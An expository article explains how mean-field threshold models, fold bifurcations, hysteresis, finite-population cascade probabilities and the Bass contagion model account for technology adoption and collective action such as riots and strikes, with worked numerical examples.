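# How mean-field and dynamical-systems methods explain technology adoption and collective action in large populations

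## From individual decisions to one equation for the adoption share

Mean-field models of adoption are equations for the share of a large population that uses a technology or takes part in a collective action such as a strike. They are useful when each person's decision depends on how many others have already made it. This dependence can lead almost everyone to take part in one population and almost no one in another with nearly the same makeup, and the models explain how.

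An app for sending money to other users is worthless to a person if none of their friends have it and quite useful if all of them do. If 5% of a city has the app, most people decide it isn't worth the effort of installing, and some of the 5% stop using it. If half the city has it, many of the rest install it. The two cases differ only in the share of people who have the app at the start.

Economists call decisions like this strategic complements, meaning that participating becomes more attractive as others participate. With strategic substitutes, it becomes less attractive. For example, the more neighbours turn up to clean a park, the less reason anyone else has to come.

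The most literal way to study such a population is an agent-based model, which simulates each agent separately, with its own state (has the app or doesn't) and its own rule for changing it. A modeller can give every agent a different income and a different circle of friends. But each run yields one outcome for one set of parameter values, so to find out what happens when installation gets slightly harder, the modeller has to run the simulation again, usually many times.

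Mean-field models track only the adoption share, x, which is the fraction of the population that has adopted or is participating. They also need a response curve, F(x), which gives the share of the population willing to participate when the adoption share is x. If F(0.5) = 0.6, then 60% of the city would find the app worth having once half the city had it. A common way to build F, used by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978, is to give each agent a threshold, the share of others who must already participate before that agent joins. F(x) is then the share of agents whose thresholds are no higher than x. F rises with x when decisions are complements and falls when they are substitutes.

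These ideas come from several fields. In rural sociology, Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, described a new seed that went from experiment to near-universal use in little over ten years, with some farmers adopting it a decade before others. The study was based on interviews with about 300 farmers, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957), Morton Grodzins wrote that white residents began to leave a neighbourhood once the proportion of Black residents passed a "tip point", and that estate agents already talked of "tipping a building". Thomas Schelling later developed formal models of this idea. The Ising model of magnets came from physics. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) describe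 it as a competition between the tendency of neighbouring atoms to align and the disordering effect of heat.

### Deriving the equation

Suppose each of N agents reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average once a month, independently of the others. An agent that reconsiders looks at the current adoption share x and participates with probability F(x). Otherwise it drops out or stays out. It keeps that choice until it next reconsiders.

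In a short stretch of time dt, measured in months, about N·dt agents reconsider. A fraction 1 − x of them are currently outside, and F(x) of those join:

inflow = N(1 − x)F(x)·dt

A fraction x are currently inside, and 1 − F(x) of those leave:

outflow = N·x(1 − F(x))·dt

Subtracting the outflow from the inflow cancels the two xF(x) terms and leaves N[F(x) − x]·dt. Dividing by N turns a number of people into a share, and dividing by dt turns a change into a rate:

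dx/dt = F(x) − x

The adoption share x moves toward the share of agents currently willing to participate, at a rate equal to the difference between the two. Akhmetzhanov, Worden and Dushoff (2013), in *Effects of mixing in threshold models of social behavior*, give a longer derivation of the same equation. They write down the probability of every possible number of participants and let the population size N grow until the random terms vanish. One agent's decision changes x by only 1/N, so chance errors largely cancel. Over a fixed period, the remaining errors are of order 1/√N, or about one percentage point among 10,000 agents. A limit theorem makes this averaging rigorous.

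The inflow and outflow formulas treat agents as interchangeable, but real people differ in lasting ways, and those who find the app easy to install will tend to be the ones who have it. Both flows are therefore smaller than the formulas imply. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination* (Dong and Wu, 2026) shows why the equation still holds. It models financial institutions that decide whether to maintain the systems for using a government bond as a common reference. An institution with running cost c joins when b·x exceeds c, where b measures the bond's quality. Within each cost group, inflow minus outflow equals the share willing to participate minus the share participating, regardless of who currently participates. Adding up the groups gives dx/dt = F(bx) − x, where F is now the distribution of costs.

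People may also be slow to act on what they want. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) models this delay by multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by a constant λ, which changes how fast the adoption share moves but not where it settles.

The derivation assumes that the population is large enough for chance not to matter, that every agent is equally exposed to everyone else, and that agents respond only to the present adoption share, with no memory of the past or forecast of the future.

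A mean-field approximation assumes equal exposure by replacing each agent's actual contacts with the population average, so that a few aggregate variables describe the whole system. Whether this assumption holds can determine the outcome. Akhmetzhanov and colleagues gave agents thresholds averaging 0.6 and started with everyone participating. Participation stayed high when each agent responded to a large neighbourhood, but almost everyone quit when each responded to a small one, even though the distribution of thresholds was the same. A small group of contacts will sometimes include few participants by chance, which makes some agents leave, and their leaving makes further such samples more likely.

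The equation also changes if people judge an innovation by the accumulated experience of earlier users. Young shows that F must then take the total of past adoption as its input instead of x. In that case, adoption that starts from zero always slows down at first, whatever the mix of people, whereas it can accelerate from the outset when F depends on x.

### Fixed points and the slope test

A specific curve makes the rest easier to see. Let

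F(x) = x² / (x² + m²)

This curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The number m is the median threshold, since F(m) = 1/2. If m = 0.4, half the city wants the app once 40% of the city has it.

A fixed point is an adoption share that reproduces itself, so that F(x) = x and dx/dt = 0. On a graph it is a place where the response curve meets the diagonal. One fixed point here is x = 0, because nobody wants an app that nobody has. The others solve x² − x + m² = 0, which gives

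x = (1 ± √(1 − 4m²)) / 2

For m = 0.4 these are 0.2 and 0.8.

A fixed point is stable if small deviations from it die out and unstable if they grow. To find out which, put the population a small distance ε away from a fixed point x\*. Near x\* the curve is almost a straight line with slope F′(x\*), so

dε/dt = (F′(x\*) − 1)·ε

A small deviation from a fixed point shrinks if the slope of F there is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The slopes at 0, 0.2 and 0.8 are 0, 1.6 and 0.4, so 0 and 0.8 are stable and 0.2 is unstable. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) gives the equivalent graphical rule that a fixed point is stable where F crosses the diagonal from above.

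The slope is the number of additional people who become willing for each additional participant. At a share of 0.2, each newcomer makes 1.6 others willing, so growth leads to more growth. The slope at zero matters most for a new product or a new harmful habit. In *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026), a model of harmful behaviour spreading through an institution, the slope at zero is the product of how strongly social pressure reaches others and how many people give way to very slight pressure. If this product is below 1, the behaviour does not spread widely from a few offenders.

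With substitutes, a continuous response curve falls and meets the diagonal exactly once. Its slope there is negative, so the single fixed point is stable and the starting share has no lasting effect. This conclusion depends on people reconsidering at different times. If everyone updates at once, x jumps to F(x) each period, and a slope below −1 at the fixed point makes the population overshoot it by more each time. *Adoption of Innovations with Contrarians and Repentant Agents* (2016) reports lasting oscillations in a simulation with synchronised updating and ten million agents, 90% of them *contrarians*, who become less willing to adopt when others do.

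### Critical mass

The unstable fixed point at 0.2 is the critical mass: the share that separates starting points that shrink from starting points that grow. A launch that signs up 19% of the city fades to nothing, and one that signs up 21% climbs to 80%. (Both move slowly at first, because the gap between F(x) and x is tiny near a fixed point.)

The starting share can matter as much as the product. *Changing the Game* (2026) contrasts two launches. The American payment service Zelle appeared inside banking apps that people already used, which gave it a built-in base of people who could send and receive payments. Windows Phone offered buyers and developers another option after the market had settled on iOS and Android, and the market stayed with those two. The cases illustrate what it means to start with a base, but neither measures a critical mass, and the two products differed in plenty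 of other ways.

### The fold and the tipping point

So far m has stayed at 0.4. Suppose the app becomes more trouble to use, perhaps because of new identity checks, and people want to see more users before they will bother. The median threshold goes up, and the fixed points move:

| Median threshold m | Critical mass | High fixed point | Slope at critical mass | Slope at high fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
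| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| above 0.50 | none | none | – | – |

As m rises to 0.5, the unstable critical mass and the stable high fixed point approach each other, merge and vanish. This is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. At m = 0.49, about 60% of the city can go on using the app indefinitely, but at m = 0.51 use can only fall to zero. Dong and Wu prove that the same pattern occurs whenever the distribution of costs has a single peak and very few agents have costs near zero. There are then exactly two positive fixed points above some level of quality and none below it.

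The collapse can be slow. At m = 0.51, when half the population is on the app, the adoption share falls by only about one percentage point a month, because the curve is still very close to the diagonal there. An observer could mistake this for a mild decline long after the high fixed point has disappeared.

The value m = 0.5 is a tipping point, meaning the value of a parameter, such as cost, at which a stable fixed point disappears and the population moves to another state. Popular usage confuses this with a critical mass, which is a share of people rather than a condition they face. Grodzins's "tip point" was a share of residents, so it is closer to a critical mass as defined here, as is the range of 5% to 20% minority share that *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* reports from US census data. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Krueger and colleagues find that some definitions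 of "tipping point" allow gradual change while others require a feedback, a threshold and persistence, and that "critical" usually means a smooth transition in physics but an abrupt jump in the tipping literature.

The confusion matters in practice. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) recounts a two-year campaign that persuaded only eleven of the two hundred families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, and explains that adoption never reached the critical mass at which it would have sustained itself. That may be right, but villagers associated boiled water with illness, and it is just as possible that the response curve lay below the diagonal everywhere, so that there was no critical mass to reach. A low and falling adoption share is consistent with both explanations, but more persuasion of the same kind helps only if a critical mass exists. Otherwise, something has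 to change the curve itself.

### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so undoing the change that caused a shift does not by itself reverse the shift. The term comes from the study of iron, whose magnetisation flips at one field strength when the field is rising and at another when it is falling.

In the app example hysteresis is total. Once use has fallen to zero, lowering m cannot revive it, because zero is stable for every positive m. The example is more realistic if a small group of enthusiasts, 5% of the city, use the app whatever anyone else does. If the other 95% respond as before, F(x) = 0.05 + 0.95·x²/(x² + m²). There are now two folds, at m of about 0.42 and 0.53. As m rises past 0.53, use drops from 47% to about 6%. If m then falls, use stays low until m reaches about 0.42, and then use climbs from 11% to 79%. Between the two folds both the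 high and low states are stable, and the city's state depends on whether use was high or low when m entered that range.

A custom can persist after it becomes unpopular as long as the high-adoption fixed point exists, and it can end quickly once that point is gone. Akhmetzhanov and colleagues give the example of Chinese footbinding, which lasted for centuries and then disappeared rapidly.

Because of hysteresis, temporary help can also have permanent effects. With the original curve and m = 0.4, an app that starts with 10% of the city will fail. A subsidy that lowers the median threshold below 0.3 brings the critical mass under 10%, and use begins to grow. Once use passes 20%, the subsidy can stop and adoption will still continue to 80%. Dong and Wu prove a general version of this for a subsidy that grows with the number of users. They also cite Crouzet and colleagues (2023), who found that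 a temporary cash shortage in India permanently raised the use of electronic payments. Pushing adoption past the critical mass would have this effect, but people may also keep an app simply because they have already gone to the trouble of setting it up.

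## Individual thresholds and cascades in a well-mixed crowd

The S-shaped response curve in the app example was a convenient choice. In a real population, the shape of F depends on who the members are, and replacing even one of them can change the outcome. Granovetter showed this with a model of a riot in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). The model applies just as well to joining a strike, adopting a new farming method or leaving a lecture.

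Each person in the model either joins the riot or stays out. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one participant. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must be rioting before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. Instigators have a threshold of zero and riot even if nobody else does. People who would never join get a threshold of 100%.

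Time passes in steps. At each step everyone sees the share x(t) now rioting, and the people whose thresholds are no higher than x(t) take part in the next step, so

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

This is the synchronised version of dx/dt = F(x) − x, and it has the same fixed points. The crowd starts at zero and F never falls as x rises, so participation can only climb, and it stops at the lowest fixed point.

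### A riot of one hundred and a riot of one

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with each whole-number threshold from 0 to 99. Thresholds here are numbers of people, which are the same as percentages in a crowd of 100. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

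If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds have 99 of their 100 members in common, but a newspaper would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among law-abiding citizens.

The response curve shows why this crowd is so fragile. In the original crowd, k + 1 people have a threshold of k or less, so at every stage exactly one more person is willing to riot than is already rioting, and the curve stays one person above the diagonal until everyone has joined. The substitution removes that margin only at one rioter, which creates a fixed point there. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that, in general, everyone joins only if, for every number L from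 zero to one less than the size of the crowd, more than L people have thresholds of L or less.

In a more extreme example, everyone in a group has a threshold of 1. Each person would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first, so nothing happens. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is far less willing to act, with an average threshold of 49.5, yet everyone in it riots.

### Normally distributed thresholds

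A crowd's thresholds are unlikely to be evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He kept the mean at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. Anyone with a threshold below zero counted as an instigator. As the standard deviation increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

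The jump is a fold bifurcation. The table gives the fixed points of the normal response curve for a very large crowd with a mean threshold of 25%.

| Standard deviation (percentage points) | Low fixed point | Critical mass | Participation reached from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 13 | none | none | nearly 100% |
| 50 | none | none | 90% |

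The low fixed point and the critical mass meet at a standard deviation of 12.22, where the curve touches the diagonal at a participation of 6.2% and has a slope of exactly 1. This fold removes the low fixed point, so the riot grows until nearly everyone joins, whereas the fold in the app example removed the high fixed point and use collapsed. A wider spread has this effect because it gives more people the low thresholds needed to start a riot. If the spread is very wide, participation falls again, toward 50%, because more and more people have thresholds too high for a riot of any size to reach.

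The average threshold is 25% in every row, but participation ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%. Granovetter concluded from such differences that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A quiet city may contain many people who would readily riot, and a large riot does not show that most participants were eager for one beforehand. The same caution applies when an innovation spreads in one village and fails in the next.

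Granovetter admitted that there was no obvious sociological reason for such a slight change in the spread of thresholds to have so large an effect. The reason is geometrical, and an observer who knew only the average threshold could not anticipate the effect.

### Schelling's static analysis

Thomas Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, published the same year, treated many of the same situations as problems of critical mass. Its examples include attendance at faculty seminars, jaywalking and applause. Granovetter had adapted the idea of a threshold from Schelling's earlier work on segregation, where a threshold is the point at which a household leaves a neighbourhood.

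According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling drew F as a smooth line and solved for the levels of participation at which nobody wants to change their choice. The main finding was that there can be several. Granovetter used the same curve but followed a crowd that starts from zero, which reaches only one of these levels. In the riot example with a standard deviation of 12, a static analysis gives three levels (4%, 8.6% and nearly 100%), while Granovetter's gives only 4%. Following the crowd from zero also shows the sudden jump in participation as the composition of the group changes, which Schelling did not emphasise.

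A smooth curve can hide how fragile a finite crowd is. In the smooth version of the evenly spaced riot, F(x) = x, so every level of participation is a fixed point. This version leaves out the one-person margin that let the finite riot grow to 100 people.

In a 1973 paper on hockey helmets and other either-or choices, Schelling wrote out how much people gain from each option at every level of participation, which makes it possible to tell whether they would all be better off at a different fixed point. Thresholds alone can't show this, because they give only the level of participation at which each person switches. Granovetter illustrates what this leaves out with a study of delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to steal cars but would lose status by refusing once others had joined in. Their thresholds were low, and nobody could tell from the thresholds alone that most of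 them disliked the result.

Giving each person a single threshold also assumes that anyone who joins at one level of participation would stay at every higher level. Granovetter's counterexample is a restaurant that people avoid when it is nearly empty or when the queue is too long. If some people behave this way, participation may never settle at a steady level.

### Crowds drawn at random

So far the thresholds in each crowd have followed the chosen distribution exactly. Suppose instead that 100 people gather at random from a city whose thresholds are evenly spread, with 1% of people at each value from 0% to 99%. The crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, in which case nobody riots. It has a further 14% chance of containing one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, in which case only the instigator riots. So at most one person riots in about half of all gatherings, even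 though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

Granovetter used this to reinterpret research on the racial disorders in American cities between 1961 and 1968. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the number and severity of disorders depended mainly on the absolute size of a city's Black population, and hardly at all on local conditions. Random sampling could produce that pattern. If any one gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding one, and a city with ten has a 35% chance, even if their residents have the same thresholds. This explanation is possible but untested, and the people who gather on a tense street corner are probably not a random sample of the city.

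Errors in measuring thresholds cause similar trouble. Granovetter reports a test by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted worse than ordinary regression when the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half. Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions they were supposed to explain.

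### The exact odds for a finite crowd

Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out the probability of every possible outcome for a crowd of any size. The crowd has N members, one of whom is certain to be an instigator. The others draw their thresholds independently from the distribution F. The probability that exactly k people end up taking part is

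P(k) = C(N−1, k−1) · Q(k) · [1 − F(k/N)]^(N−k)

C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 people who follow the instigator. Q(k) is the probability that a particular group of k people, including the instigator, recruits all its members. The last factor is the probability that all N − k people outside the group have thresholds above k/N and so stay out.

To find Q(k), consider the group of k on its own. Its cascade has to stop at some size from 1 to k, so the probabilities of those outcomes add up to 1. Subtracting all the outcomes in which it stops early leaves

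Q(k) = 1 − Σ C(k−1, j−1) · Q(j) · [1 − F(j/N)]^(k−j), summed over j from 1 to k − 1

with Q(1) = 1, because the instigator always acts. Each Q(k) follows from the smaller ones.

In a crowd of three whose thresholds are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, F(x) = x, and the recursion gives Q(2) = Q(3) = 1/3. The riot stops at one person with probability 4/9, stops at two with probability 2/9, and includes all three with probability 3/9. The first probability is easy to check, since the riot stops at one only if both of the others have thresholds above 1/3, and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

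For uniform thresholds, the recursion has the solution Q(k) = k^(k−2) / N^(k−1), so the chance that everyone joins is exactly 1/N. Everyone was certain to riot in Granovetter's crowd of 100 with evenly spaced thresholds, but if the thresholds are drawn at random from the same distribution, everyone riots only 1% of the time, even with a guaranteed instigator. The average share taking part is about √(π/(2N)), or roughly 12 people in a crowd of 100 and 125 in a crowd of 10,000.

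### How quickly chance stops mattering

Larger crowds follow the deterministic map more closely, but the size needed for a close match depends on the distribution of thresholds. Fontanari compared two families of distributions, both with a parameter α that controls how many people have very low thresholds. In an infinite population, a single instigator sets off a large cascade when α is below 1 and fails to when it is above 1. In a finite population, the outcome is uncertain in a critical region around α = 1.

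In the first family F(x) = x^α, and the infinite population jumps from no participation to full participation as α falls below 1. Near α = 1, the whole curve lies at a distance from the diagonal proportional to |α − 1|. In a crowd of N people, random sampling shifts the curve by about 1/√N, so chance matters only when |α − 1| is no larger than about 1/√N. The critical region therefore shrinks as N^(−1/2) and is ten times narrower in a crowd 100 times larger.

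The second family adds a cluster of people with very high thresholds, whose size depends on a second parameter, β, between 0 and 1. Participation now grows smoothly from zero as α falls below 1, but extremely slowly at first. With β = 1/2 and α = 0.9, only about 0.15% of an infinite population takes part.

The critical region for this family shrinks only as 1/ln N, so increasing the crowd from 100 to 10,000 halves it. This is because the instigator recruits about β·N^(1−α) people on average in the first step of the cascade, and N raised to a small power changes slowly with N. With β = 1/2, the average exceeds one recruit only if α is below about 0.86 in a crowd of 100, 0.93 in a crowd of 10,000 and 0.96 in a population of 100 million. The infinite-population answer can therefore be misleading for such a distribution even in a population the size of a country.

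### Starting with a sizeable group

Strike organisers rarely rely on one person. In a later paper with the same title, *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) assumed that a fixed share of the population takes part from the start and asked how large that share must be for everyone else to join.

With F(x) = x^α and α above 1, the required share is 1 − 1/α, or one third for α = 1.5. Just below that share, all but a few people join, and the number left out falls smoothly to zero as the initial group grows. The critical region around the required share shrinks as N^(−1/3), more slowly than N^(−1/2).

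The exponent comes from the end of the cascade, when only a small number of holdouts, z, remain. At the required share, the cascade's tendency to stop is proportional to z²/N, while random variation in the number of holdouts is about √z. The two are similar in size when z is around N^(2/3), or N^(−1/3) as a share of the population. In the simulations for α = 1.5, the share of holdouts at the critical point was about 1.52·N^(−1/3), which is 15% of a population of 1,000 and 1.5% of a population of a million.

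The outcome is more sensitive to the initial share when the transition is a fold. Ishikawa and Fontanari used the bell-shaped distribution F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, for which the required initial share is 1/9. With slightly less, the cascade stalls at about 25% participation, and with slightly more it reaches everyone. At exactly 1/9, in the limit of a very large population, half of all crowds stall near 25% and half reach full participation. Average participation is therefore 62.5%, although no individual crowd ends up near that level.

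The critical region here shrinks as N^(−1/2). But at the critical share, cascades in finite crowds complete less than half the time, and the gap below one half shrinks only as N^(−1/6). A population must be a million times larger to make this gap ten times smaller, and the gap was still visible in simulations with ten million agents. An organiser whose group is close to the required size therefore cannot rely on a large population to make the outcome predictable.

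### Large cascades against the odds

Even where the deterministic map predicts that one instigator will fail, a crowd could by luck contain the right mix of thresholds for a large riot. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, calculated how unlikely this is. When recruits are ordered by threshold, the first must have a threshold of at most 1/N, the second at most 2/N, and so on. A crowd with many low thresholds can therefore still fail to produce a large riot if there is a gap between them.

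When thresholds are uniformly distributed, avoiding gaps is the same problem as a puzzle about parking. Each of n drivers on a one-way street has a favourite among n spaces and takes the next free space if the favourite is occupied. If the drivers choose their favourites at random, the probability that they all find a space is about e/n, where e is about 2.718. Likewise, if 100 recruits all have thresholds low enough to join a riot of the final size, the probability that their thresholds are spaced closely enough for the riot to reach that size is only about 2.7%.

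When high thresholds are more common than low ones, gaps are a much greater obstacle. Fontanari's earlier paper, which derived the exact formula, used an approximation that ignored gaps in large populations, and the new analysis corrects it. For F(x) = x², the corrected formula implies that the chance of one instigator bringing in exactly half the crowd falls roughly as e^(−0.30N), compared with e^(−0.14N) under the old approximation. In a crowd of 100, the chance is about one in ten trillion under the corrected formula and one in two million under the old approximation.

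The analysis also describes what the lucky crowds look like, and there are four cases:

- If low thresholds are the most common, the recruits look like an ordinary sample of people with low thresholds.
- If high thresholds are the most common, the recruits' thresholds are evenly spaced, with just enough people willing at each stage. The crowd has come to resemble Granovetter's riot of 100.
- If middling thresholds are the most common, the recruits to a large enough cascade are evenly spaced at the low end and follow the usual distribution above it.
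- If both extremes are common, the recruits to a large enough cascade follow the usual distribution at the low end and are evenly spaced above it.

These probabilities fall exponentially with population size, so chance variation in who turned up is a poor explanation for a mass movement in a large city, unless the city was already close to a fold. A change in people's thresholds or a larger initial group is more plausible.

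Fontanari also corrects the expected number of participants for the family with a cluster of very high thresholds. At α = 1, each participant recruits β others on average, so the expected total is 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β). For β = 1/2, that is two people at any population size, not the 1.20 found in the earlier paper's simulations. The correction does not change the rates at which the critical regions shrink.

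### Spontaneous instigators

All of these results assume that people apply their thresholds exactly. Someone with a threshold of 10% waits forever at 9% and joins without fail at 10%. Real people are more erratic, and an unexpected volunteer might fill the gap that stops a riot. Macy and Evtushenko tested this by simulation. They replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of joining of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

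where T is the person's threshold and L is current participation, both in percentage points. With m = 0.2, the value in most of their tests, a person joins half the time when participation equals their threshold, 12% of the time when it is ten points short and 2% of the time when it is twenty points short. Participants could also drop out.

The simulations used 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's normal distribution (mean 25, standard deviation 12.2). When people applied their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people behaved erratically, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 steps, so randomness in individual decisions made the collective outcome more predictable. A sharp threshold with a flat 3% error rate gave much the same result as the gradual response curve, which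 shows that the errors were responsible rather than the smoother response.

The fold accounts for much of this. A person who behaves erratically is like someone who draws a new threshold at every step from a range around the old one. At m = 0.2, these draws have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Combined with the standard deviation of 12.2 points between people, this gives a total standard deviation of about 15 points, well past the fold at 12.2.

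By the same reasoning, the fragile point has moved, and a crowd whose own thresholds have a standard deviation of roughly 8 would now be close to the fold. Macy and Evtushenko found a second region of unpredictable outcomes, among crowds that always fail when people apply their thresholds exactly. In these crowds, a few people who act before their thresholds are met sometimes start a cascade that the crowd had too few instigators to start. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring, though people who had concealed their real views would produce the same surprise.

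In these simulations, the errors made some doomed cascades succeed but never made a cascade fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko infer that an unexpected failure to mobilise is more likely to result from who happened to be in the crowd, while an unexpected success is more likely to result from how somebody happened to behave.

When people behaved erratically, everyone in crowds of 1,000 joined within ten steps, but outcomes in groups of ten with the same thresholds in percentage terms still varied widely. After 100 steps, their standard deviation was 21 percentage points, compared with 27 under exact thresholds. A group of ten has larger gaps between its members' thresholds and fewer people who might bridge them by accident, so its organisers still need to make sure that the instigators turn up.

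## Adoption that spreads by contact

For many innovations, people only need to come across a product to consider buying it, whereas a person with a threshold of 30% is not swayed by the first 29 adopters in a group of 100. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard model of adoption by contact in 1969.

### The Bass equation

Suppose people adopt in two ways. They may adopt spontaneously, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, at a rate p. They may also adopt after contact with someone who has the product. If contacts are random, a share x of them are with adopters, so this happens at a rate qx. In a short time dt, each of the N(1 − x) people who have not yet adopted does so with probability (p + qx)·dt. Nobody gives the product up. Dividing the expected number of new adopters by N and by dt gives

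dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

This is a mean-field equation. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe a version by Niu (2002) in which individuals adopt one at a time at random, and its path approaches the Bass curve as the population grows. If nobody has the product at the start, the solution is

x(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

If each person buys once, sales are proportional to dx/dt. They rise at first because non-adopters meet more and more adopters, and later fall because few non-adopters remain. Sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), when the adoption share is (q − p)/(2q). If p is larger than q, sales fall from launch.

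Typical values for past products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. With these values, sales start at 3% of the market per year and peak at 11% after about 6.2 years, when 46% of people have adopted. After ten years, 81% have adopted. About a fifth of eventual adopters adopt spontaneously.

### Why there is no critical mass

If p is above zero, the adoption share grows whenever it is below 100%. Full adoption is therefore the only fixed point, and every starting share leads to it. A weak launch delays full adoption but doesn't prevent it. If p is zero, adoption can't start without a first adopter, but any positive share still grows to 100%.

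Adoption can fail if people also abandon the product. Suppose adopters quit at a rate μ and become potential adopters again:

dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x) − μx

With p = 0, adoption survives under the same condition as an epidemic. An adopter keeps the product for 1/μ on average and, while adopters are rare, recruits q/μ others in that time. If q/μ is above 1, adoption settles at 1 − μ/q from any positive start. Otherwise it dies out. For q = 0.38, adoption settles at 47% if μ is 0.2 and dies out if μ is 0.4.

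As μ rises toward q, the stable adoption share shrinks smoothly to zero, whereas at a fold it would collapse suddenly. If μ then falls again, adoption recovers, provided a few adopters are left. With spontaneous adoption, the product never dies out completely. For example, when p = 0.03 and μ = 0.4, 22% of people still have it in the long run.

### One S-curve, several explanations

The Bass curve is S-shaped when q is larger than p, but an S-curve is weak evidence of contagion because other processes can also produce one. Young (2009) compared contagion with two of them: social influence, as in the threshold model, and social learning, in which people adopt once the experience of earlier users convinces them.

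To show how similar the curves can look, Young plotted a Bass curve with p = 0.0025 and q = 0.75 beside the solution of dx/dt = x^1.2·(1 − x) starting from 1%. The two are hard to tell apart by eye, yet no contagion model can produce the power-law curve. The difference appears in the quantity

h = (dx/dt) / (x(1 − x))

which is the adoption rate per remaining non-adopter, divided by the share of adopters. In the Bass model h = q + p/x, which falls as x grows. Young proves that h also falls if people differ in p and q in any way whatever. The most receptive people tend to adopt first, which leaves a less receptive pool. For the power-law curve h = x^0.2, which rises. Between 2% and 50% adoption, h falls from 0.875 to 0.755 on the Bass curve and rises from 0.46 to 0.87 on the other.

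| Process | Shape of the adoption curve, for any mix of people |
|---|---|
| Delay alone, with no influence between people | Slows down from the start, so never S-shaped |
| Contagion | h always falls, and adoption never accelerates past 50% |
| Social influence | h can rise, and adoption can accelerate past 50% |
| Social learning | Slows down at first, but can later accelerate past 50% |

These tests can rule out contagion but can't establish it. With the response curve F(x) = x + (p + qx)(1 − x), the threshold model dx/dt = F(x) − x becomes exactly the Bass equation. For p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, it describes an unremarkable population in which 3% of people have a threshold of zero and the rest have thresholds spread between 0% and 100%, with low ones somewhat more common. F(x) stays above x until adoption is complete, so this population has no critical mass either. No one could ever tell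 from sales figures whether its members were responding to contact or to the adoption share.

Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, similarly concluded that social learning and differences between adopters, for example in wealth, could each explain typical adoption curves and the typical spread of an innovation across a region. Young also regards the shape of the curve as no substitute for good data on individuals.

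### Estimating the final market size

A company launching a product would like to know how many people will eventually buy it. If N is this number, Y is the number of buyers so far and p is zero, then Y grows at the rate r = q(1 − Y/N). *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, a 2019 analysis, rearranges this as

N = qY / (q − r)

Early on, r is almost equal to q, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Suppose a product has 1,000 buyers and q is 0.38. A measured growth rate of 0.37 implies a final market of 38,000, while 0.36 implies 19,000. One of the paper's fits gave a final solar capacity of about 3 gigawatts, with a very wide confidence interval. That estimate was close to the capacity that already existed and half the minimum target.

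*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) shows how much data a forecaster needs to estimate N, the number of potential buyers. If adoption followed the equation exactly, any short stretch of the curve would determine N. But individuals adopt at random times, which hides the slight slowdown needed to estimate N. After k adoptions, a fraction k/N of potential buyers has already adopted, so adoption is slower by about that fraction. The average time between those adoptions varies randomly by a fraction of about 1/√k. The slowdown becomes visible when k/N exceeds 1/√k, which requires about N^(2/3) adoptions, or 10,000 in a market of a million.

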